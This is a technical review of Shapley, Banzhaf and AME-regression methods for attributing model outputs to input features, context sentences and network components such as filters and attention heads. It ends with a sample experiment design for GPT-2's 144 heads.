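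Real models may rarely behave like this. On house-price data, Hiraki and colleagues found that ESENSC stayed close to the exact Shapley values for a neural network and for boosted trees, and that it compared well with KernelSHAP and permutation sampling. They could check accuracy only up to 16 features, and all but eight were random noise. For larger inputs, up to 512 features, they measured only running time, which grew roughly in proportion to the number of features.

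### Sparse regression for long inputs

Lin and colleagues tested the AME only on training data, and none of the feature-attribution papers discussed here uses their regression. Judging by its assumptions, the regression could help most when an input has many parts but only a few affect the output. It would save little computation on a table with a few dozen columns.

The method of filling in absent features also affects sparsity. In the hiring example, marginal replacement gives one feature a non-zero value, while conditional replacement gives two. In the diabetes study, switching from marginal to conditional replacement raises the number from three to ten. Sparse regression is therefore better suited to methods that use a baseline, marginal replacement or plain deletion.

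Sparse regression on features is older than the AME. LIME (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) removes random features from an input and fits a linear model with few non-zero coefficients to the resulting predictions. It gives more weight to altered inputs close to the original, which shifts its scores towards contributions to large sets of features. The widely used SHAP library can also select features with LASSO before running KernelSHAP. This risks dropping a feature that matters, as happened with a corrupted image in Lin and colleagues' MNIST test.

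Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2022), in *Accelerating Shapley Explanation via Contributive Cooperator Selection*, assume another kind of sparsity, in which each feature interacts strongly with only a few others. They use the model's gradients to find those few. With 32 evaluations per feature, their method picks four partners and evaluates the model on all 16 of their subsets, with and without the feature. This works even when every feature matters, but it requires a differentiable model, and the total number of evaluations still grows in proportion to N.

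The closest existing method to the AME regression is *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024), which estimates how much each sentence in a language model's input led it to write a particular statement. It deletes sentences at random, each with probability 1/2, and measures how likely the model is to produce the same statement from what remains. The utility is the log-odds of that probability q, ln(q/(1 − q)), and LASSO estimates each sentence's effect on it. Apart from the choice of utility, this is the AME regression with p fixed at 1/2, so without the LASSO penalty and with unlimited samples it would give Banzhaf values.

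In one example, 32 random deletions were enough to estimate how each sentence in a 98-sentence text affected the answer, which depended mainly on two of them. Leave-one-out would need 99 forward passes, and the AME sample-size formula with c = 16 gives about 212. Fewer passes probably suffice here because a forward pass has no training noise and the two sentences had nearly additive effects on the log-odds.

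Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the method on up to 1,000 examples from each of three question-answering and summarization datasets, using two small models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. With 32 deletions, it generally matched or beat scores based on attention, gradients, text similarity and leave-one-out. One measure was how well the scores predicted the effect of new random deletions, which favours a regression fitted to the same kind of deletions. The other, more independent measure was how much the statement's probability dropped after the top-ranked sentences were removed. When the researchers planted malicious instructions in the text, the method ranked the planted text first more than 95 per cent of the time, though such an attack, like poisoned training data, is an unusually sparse case.

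A fixed p of 1/2 works poorly when a text repeats the same information. Suppose several sentences each contain the answer, and the score is 1 if at least one of them remains and 0 otherwise. Each sentence then receives the following value:

| Sentences with the answer | Shapley | p fixed at 1/2 | p drawn from 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.002 | 0.04 |

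With ten such sentences and 32 sampled texts at p = 0.5, the chance that at least one text lacks all ten is only about 3 per cent, so the regression would usually detect no effect. Varying p, as the AME does, should help with repetitive texts such as a set of news reports on the same event. This would be a simple change to ContextCite, and Lin and colleagues' EMNIST test with p fixed at 0.5 suggests it could matter a lot.

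Later work builds on the same regression. *SelfCite* (2025) describes how to turn ContextCite's scores into citations. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) applies the regression to individual tokens, the short pieces of text a language model reads, and notes that LASSO can need fewer deletions than there are players. Going from 98 sentences to 10,000 tokens only doubles log₂N, but k may grow much more because the effect of one important sentence can be spread over dozens of tokens. The two-level design that Lin and colleagues developed for grouped data would fit this problem, with sentences as groups and tokens as members.

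## Do the methods transfer to neurons, attention heads and other network components?

In *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers use the same few techniques to attribute a model's behaviour to input features, training data and network components. In all three fields, researchers remove or change parts and measure the effect, use gradients, or fit a linear approximation, so a method from one field may work in another. The paper's table of representative methods lists Beta Shapley under training data only and omits the AME. For components, the only Shapley method listed is Neuron Shapley, and the cell for other game-theoretic methods is empty.

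A limited literature search found no later study that applies Beta Shapley or the full AME regression to network components. The closest evidence comes from Shapley values of image filters and regressions on random ablations, which remove components by replacing their outputs, for example with zero.

### Finding the most important filters

In *Neuron Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou looked for the 100 most important filters in Inception-v3. They stopped each permutation of removals early and used a bandit algorithm to choose which filters to keep sampling. After each permutation, the algorithm updates a confidence interval for every filter's value. It then samples only the filters whose interval contains the 100th largest estimate, because the others are clearly inside or outside the top 100.

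On SqueezeNet, a smaller network with 2,976 filters, the bandit algorithm needed about one eleventh as many samples as ordinary permutation sampling, and the values from the two methods had a rank correlation of 0.988. On Inception-v3, the computation used 3,000 permutations, most of which stopped before 1,500 removals. That is about 4.5 million evaluations (the paper gives ten times this number, probably by mistake), each on 128 images. The computation took 21 hours on 100 machines.

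| Filters removed from Inception-v3 | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 74% |
| 10 with the highest values | 38% |
| 20 with the highest values | 8% |
| 20 at random | 74% |

Destroying the network's accuracy required removing about twice as many filters when they were ranked by neuron conductance, a gradient method, as when they were ranked by Shapley value. The Shapley ranking also did better than leave-one-out at finding filters that matter to one class of images, such as zebras. These results show that Shapley values can be used to find important filters, but Ghorbani and Zou did not try other weights over set sizes.

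### How close component regression comes to the AME

*Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (Shah, Ilyas and Mądry, 2024) presents COAR, a regression method for components. COAR ablates a fixed number of randomly chosen components, records the model's output on one example, and repeats this many times. It then fits a linear regression that predicts the output from which components remain. For classifiers, the output is the margin, which is the correct class's score minus the highest score of any other class.

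They tested whether the coefficients predicted the effect of new random ablations. The table shows the average correlation between predicted and actual outputs when the new ablations removed the same share of components.

| Network and task | Components | Share ablated | Evaluations per component | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | about 2,300 filters | 10% | 22 | 0.74 |
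| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 22,720 filters | 5% | 4.4 | 0.65 |
| GPT-2, short stories | 64,512 weight vectors | 2.5% | 3.1 | 0.85 |
| Phi-2, yes-or-no questions | 55,552 blocks of 10 weight vectors | 2.5% | 1.8 | 0.66 |

A correlation of 0.65 means that the linear scores account for about 42 per cent of the variation in the output. The rest comes from estimation error and interactions between components. Leave-one-out, the best of the four alternatives, reached a correlation of 0.34 on ResNet-50. COAR still did better there with 20,000 samples, a fifth of its full number, than leave-one-out did with 22,721 evaluations. Ablating many random components at once therefore gave more information per forward pass than ablating one at a time.

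COAR's coefficients are almost the same as an AME with one fixed inclusion probability. When COAR ablates 5 per cent of the components, the matching probability is p = 0.95. To compare two components i and j, let R be a random set of the others. If each component is present with probability p, then

AME(i) = p · E[U(R with i and j) − U(R with j)] + (1 − p) · E[U(R with i) − U(R)].

The formula for j swaps i and j. Subtracting it cancels the terms with both components and with neither, which leaves

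AME(i) − AME(j) = E[U(R with i) − U(R with j)].

As with datamodels, the difference between two COAR coefficients is the average effect of replacing j with i. The only difference from the AME is that the size of R is fixed in COAR rather than slightly variable. With 22,720 components and p = 0.95, the AME's coin flips ablate 1,136 components on average, with a standard deviation of 33, so nearly all sets lack between 4.7 and 5.3 per cent of the components. The two methods should therefore rank components almost identically.

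Because the sets have a fixed size, COAR's coefficients match the AME only up to a common shift. The shift doesn't affect the correlations in the table, but it can change a coefficient's sign, and therefore whether a component appears to help or harm. Drawing each component independently would make it possible to estimate the shift, but the sets would still be so similar in size that they would provide little information about it.

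COAR's success is good evidence that AME-style regression works on components at a single p near 1. Shah and colleagues do not vary p or describe a sparsity penalty, so their work does not test those two parts of Lin and colleagues' method.

### LASSO on attention heads

An attention head is a part of a language model that moves information between positions in the text. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) pruned heads from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and included LASSO as a baseline. They studied three groups of three layers, at the start, middle and end of the network. Each group had 96 heads, and they left the rest of the network intact.

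For each group, they drew 5,000 random sets of heads. For each set, they zeroed the outputs of the heads not in the set and scaled up the remaining outputs to compensate. The utility was accuracy on 120 multiple-choice questions about US history. Each evaluation took about 1.7 seconds on one H100 graphics processor, so 5,000 took about two and a half hours.

Because the sets were uniformly random, each head was present with probability 1/2. With p = 1/2 and √v = 2, the AME features are +1 for a present head and −1 for an absent one, so the LASSO baseline is the AME regression with fixed p. It estimates the Banzhaf value, with some bias from the penalty. This is the nearest thing to a direct test of the AME estimator on network components.

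ProxySPEX fits boosted decision trees to the same 5,000 scores, extracts the strongest interactions, and searches for the set of heads with the highest predicted accuracy. On the remaining 111 questions, its pruned models were more accurate than LASSO's in every layer group and at every pruning level tested. With so few questions, each accuracy figure has a standard error of about four percentage points, so the consistent advantage is more convincing than any single comparison. However, the comparisons within a layer group aren't independent, because they all use the same 5,000 scores.

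LASSO's weaker results are more likely to come from giving each head a single score than from having too few samples. With 96 heads and c = 16, Lin and colleagues' budget formula allows for about 47 influential heads in 5,000 evaluations. But when each head has a single score, two heads that can replace each other both score fairly high, and LASSO may keep both, while ProxySPEX can detect the overlap and keep one. The same problem arises when people select training data by adding up values, and a more accurate AME would not solve it.

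One could also calculate other values from the fitted trees, since Butler and colleagues give formulas for several, including the Shapley and Banzhaf values. But about 95 per cent of their random sets have between 38 and 58 of the 96 heads, so a Shapley value calculated from this fit gives most of its weight to set sizes that were rare in the data used to fit the trees.

### Shapley values in pruning

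Other recent work uses Shapley values for pruning but doesn't test Beta weights or the AME. *Efficient Shapley Value-based Non-Uniform Pruning of Large Language Models* (2025) treats whole layers as players and prunes more from layers with low values. The stated aim is to preserve performance better than pruning every layer equally. Sparse regression is unlikely to help with so few players, since a model has only a few dozen layers and most probably matter.

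*A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) scores attention heads without ablating anything. It measures the entropy of each head's attention pattern, meaning how unpredictable the pattern is across inputs, and the joint entropy of groups of heads. It then uses a shortened Shapley formula:

φ(i) = Δ(i) + ½ · Σⱼ Δ(i, j).

Δ(i) is what head i contributes alone, and Δ(i, j) is what heads i and j contribute together minus the sum of their individual contributions. In the three-player game with near-duplicates a and b, Δ(a) is 0.6 and Δ(a, b) is −0.5, so a gets 0.6 − 0.25 = 0.35, the correct Shapley value. The formula is exact if there are no interactions among three or more players.

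This saves computation by changing the utility. A head can have a varied attention pattern even if later layers ignore its output, so it would score highly without affecting predictions. We therefore can't tell from these values whether ablation-based Shapley values are sparse or easy to estimate.

*Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) divides the importance of one attention head among its three input channels, called queries, keys and values. Because there are only three channels, it can use the exact Shapley formula.

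### Are component values sparse?

Lin and colleagues' O(k log N) rate needs most values to be zero or very small. Ghorbani and Zou describe the values in Inception-v3 as very sparse, but a few large values with a long tail of small ones fit the removal results better than strict sparsity does. The network collapses when 20 targeted filters are removed, which suggests sparsity, but it also breaks when about 10 per cent of the filters are removed at random. A random tenth contains, on average, only two of the top 20 filters, so the many filters with small values must matter together.

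Sparsity is more plausible when the question is about one narrow behaviour. Shah and colleagues looked for components whose scores differed between target images and reference images, then ablated the most extreme ones:

- Removing 8 of ResNet-50's 22,720 filters reduced accuracy on photographs of chain-link fences from 66 to 20 per cent, while overall accuracy stayed about the same.
- A ResNet-18 trained on poisoned data classified many images with a blue square as aeroplanes. Removing 25 filters raised its accuracy on images with the square from 37 to 84 per cent, and changed accuracy on other images by no more than one point.

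These edits show that a few components can be enough to change a behaviour, but not that all the other components have values near zero, even for the target images.

A sparse method could use the same comparison, with the average margin on target images minus the average margin on reference images as its utility. Because the values are linear in the utility, each component's value is its value on the target images minus its value on the reference images. A filter that contributes equally to both margins therefore scores zero. The values are probably sparser for this utility than for overall accuracy, but no one has measured how much sparser.

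### Components that lower the score

Monotonicity fails whenever a component pushes the output away from the right answer. Ghorbani and Zou found such filters in a SqueezeNet trained to classify gender from photographs of faces. They calculated each filter's value from the network's accuracy on a set of faces with equal numbers of black and white women and men, then removed the filters with the most negative values. Accuracy on images not used to calculate the values rose from 54.7 to 81.9 per cent for black women's faces, and from 84.9 to 91.7 per cent on average.

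Shah and colleagues also found that removing 26 of 22,720 filters from a network that predicts whether a person has blond hair raised its accuracy on blond men, the group it classified least accurately, from 47 to 85 per cent. Overall test accuracy fell by 5 per cent, so some of these filters had helped the network classify other people correctly.

The AME regression can still assign negative values, but the bound on its total error as an estimate of the Shapley value no longer holds. Lin and colleagues' knockoff filter treats negative coefficients as zero, so one would have to reverse the sign of the score to find harmful components with it.

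### Large sets or small ones?

Training data and network components differ most in which set sizes are informative. In Lin and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test, the score changed between about 10 and 50 per cent of the data. Inception-v3's accuracy, by contrast, has already collapsed when 90 per cent of its filters remain, so it changes almost entirely among the largest tenth of set sizes.

| Rule | Weight on sets with at least 90% of 17,216 filters |
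|---|---|
| Beta(16, 1) | practically 0 |
| Beta(1, 1), Shapley | 10% |
| Beta(1, 4) | 34% |
| Beta(1, 16) | 81% |

Beta(16, 1), Kwon and Zou's best choice for finding wrong labels, gives most weight to small sets, so on components it would measure differences between networks that no longer work. This suggests that components may need more weight on large sets, as in Beta(1, 16). That is an inference from how networks fail when few components remain, and no experiment has compared these weights on components. Kwon and Zou's signal-to-noise theorem doesn't settle the question, because it assumes that the other players are independent draws from one source, while a network's filters are fixed and learned together.

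Reversing the weights may also bring little improvement. The Shapley value gives 90 per cent of its weight to sizes at which adding a filter changes almost nothing, so those sizes barely affect the filters' values or their ranking. Stopping permutations early already avoids most of the wasted evaluations. Compared with this truncated Shapley value, Beta(1, 16) mainly gives more weight to networks with very few missing filters.

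The AME is more sensitive to the range of p. With Lin and colleagues' usual grid of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, every run would remove about a fifth or more of Inception-v3's filters. Nearly every score would be close to chance, so the regression would have almost no variation to fit. Values of p between 0.9 and 1 would work better, but they increase the noise. At p = 0.95, each component is absent from only one run in 20, and v is 21, compared with 5.2 for the usual grid.

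The useful range of p also depends on the network. Shah and colleagues found that zeroing 15 per cent of the components greatly reduced accuracy for ResNets but not for vision transformers. Anyone applying the AME to a new network would first need to measure how the score changes with p.

### Backup components

Redundant components are a reason to include smaller sets. Suppose either of two attention heads is enough to raise the score by 0.8, so a head adds 0.8 if the other is absent and nothing if it is present. If the other is present with probability p, the head's expected contribution is 0.8(1 − p), which is larger when sets are smaller.

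| Rule | Value of each head |
|---|---|
| Beta(16, 1) | 0.75 |
| Shapley | 0.40 |
| Beta(1, 16) | 0.05 |
| AME with p fixed at 0.95 | 0.04 |
| Leave-one-out | 0 |

The weights that avoid a collapsed network therefore almost hide a pair of heads that together account for 0.8. One possible compromise is to let only a small group of components be absent, as Butler and colleagues did. Each of their groups contains 96 of the model's 1,024 heads, so the network may still work when most of the group is missing. Small sets can then reveal backups within the group. But backups outside the group are always present and can still hide the group's effect.

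An experiment by Ghorbani and Zou supports the concern about redundancy. They trained a second SqueezeNet with dropout, which switches off random filters during training to discourage the network from depending on any one of them. Its Shapley values were closer to zero, and it could lose almost half of its filters, lowest-valued first, without much harm. A low value in such a network may mean that other filters can do the same work. Removing the 30 highest-valued filters still destroyed its accuracy, so not every function was redundant.

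### What replaces an ablated component

The value of a component, like that of an input feature, depends on what replaces it when it is removed. Suppose a filter outputs 5 for every image and later layers rely on this constant. Setting the output to zero (zero ablation) may ruin the network's performance, whereas setting it to its mean (mean ablation) changes nothing. The filter's value is therefore zero under every semivalue with mean ablation, but can be large with zero ablation. Ghorbani and Zou chose mean ablation because it preserves the average signal that later layers receive.

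A third option is to take the output from a different input, as *Circuit Fingerprints* does with a contrasting prompt. This measures what distinguishes the two inputs, so a component that does the same essential work on both receives no credit.

Shah and colleagues point out that ablation gives later layers inputs unlike those they normally receive, rather than really removing a component. They also tried a milder method that halves a component's output. On ResNet-18, its scores were very similar to those from zero ablation and predicted the effects of zero ablation. The similarity is reassuring, but they compared only these two methods on one network.

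Halving components' outputs could also reduce the problem of collapse. When Shah and colleagues did this to 30 per cent of ResNet-18's components, the model's outputs remained strongly correlated with the original ones. COAR's predictions had a correlation above 0.75 for most shares of components up to 40 per cent. An AME with milder ablation could therefore use a wider range of p, although its scores would measure the effect of weakening a component rather than losing it.

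### A design for 144 attention heads

The smallest GPT-2 model has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, or 144 players. If about ten heads matter for a task, Lin and colleagues' formula with c = 16 gives

M = 16 · 10 · log₂144 ≈ 1,150 evaluations.

By comparison, 100 untruncated permutations take 100 · 144 = 14,400. An AME experiment could proceed as follows:

1. Choose a fixed set of prompts and a score between 0 and 1, such as the average probability of the correct answer.
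2. Replace the output of each absent head with its mean over a separate set of prompts.
3. Run a few dozen random sets at different values of p to find where the score changes.
4. If it changes between 0.6 and 0.9, draw p from 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 with equal probability. This gives v ≈ 6.6.
5. Evaluate 1,150 random sets, construct the AME features, fit the regression and multiply the coefficients by √v.
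6. Check the fit on new random sets, and ablate the highest-scoring heads together to test whether they matter.

The permutation method takes 12.5 times as many evaluations, but the two counts do not give the same accuracy. The constant 16 comes from experiments on poisoned training images, and k = 10 is a guess. The methods also estimate different quantities, since permutations estimate the Shapley value and this grid gives no weight to small sets.

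For a rough comparison of the errors, suppose a head's marginal contributions have a standard deviation of 0.05 and the part of the score that the AME regression can't explain has a standard deviation of 0.1.

| Method | Evaluations | Approximate standard error per head |
|---|---|---|
| 100 permutations | 14,400 | 0.005 |
| 8 permutations | 1,152 | 0.018 |
| AME features, ordinary regression | 1,150 | 0.008 |

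With these assumed numbers, the AME regression is less accurate than sampling 100 permutations but more accurate than permutation sampling with the same number of evaluations. If heads interact strongly, the regression leaves more unexplained and could lose this advantage.

The last row uses ordinary regression instead of LASSO. With 1,150 scores for 144 heads, the regression has a unique solution, and a head's value of 0.08 would be ten times the standard error. LASSO would save little with so few players, because k · log₂N is 72, half the number of heads, and it exceeds 144 once more than 20 heads matter.

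Saving evaluations also matters less. Even at 1.7 seconds per evaluation, which is what Butler and colleagues needed for the much larger Llama model, 1,150 evaluations take about half an hour and 14,400 take less than seven hours. For a few hundred heads, it may be better to use the extra hours for an unbiased estimate that doesn't assume sparsity.

LASSO is more useful when components are much smaller. Shah and colleagues' method, COAR, used 200,000 evaluations for the 82,944 weight vectors of a vision transformer. If only 50 of them mattered, the formula with c = 16 would give about 13,000. But Shah and colleagues ablated 5 per cent at a time, and at p = 0.95 v is about four times as large as for the grid behind that constant. If the number of evaluations grows in proportion to v, as in Lin and colleagues' bound, LASSO would need about 53,000, still roughly a quarter of what COAR used,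 provided the values are as sparse as assumed.
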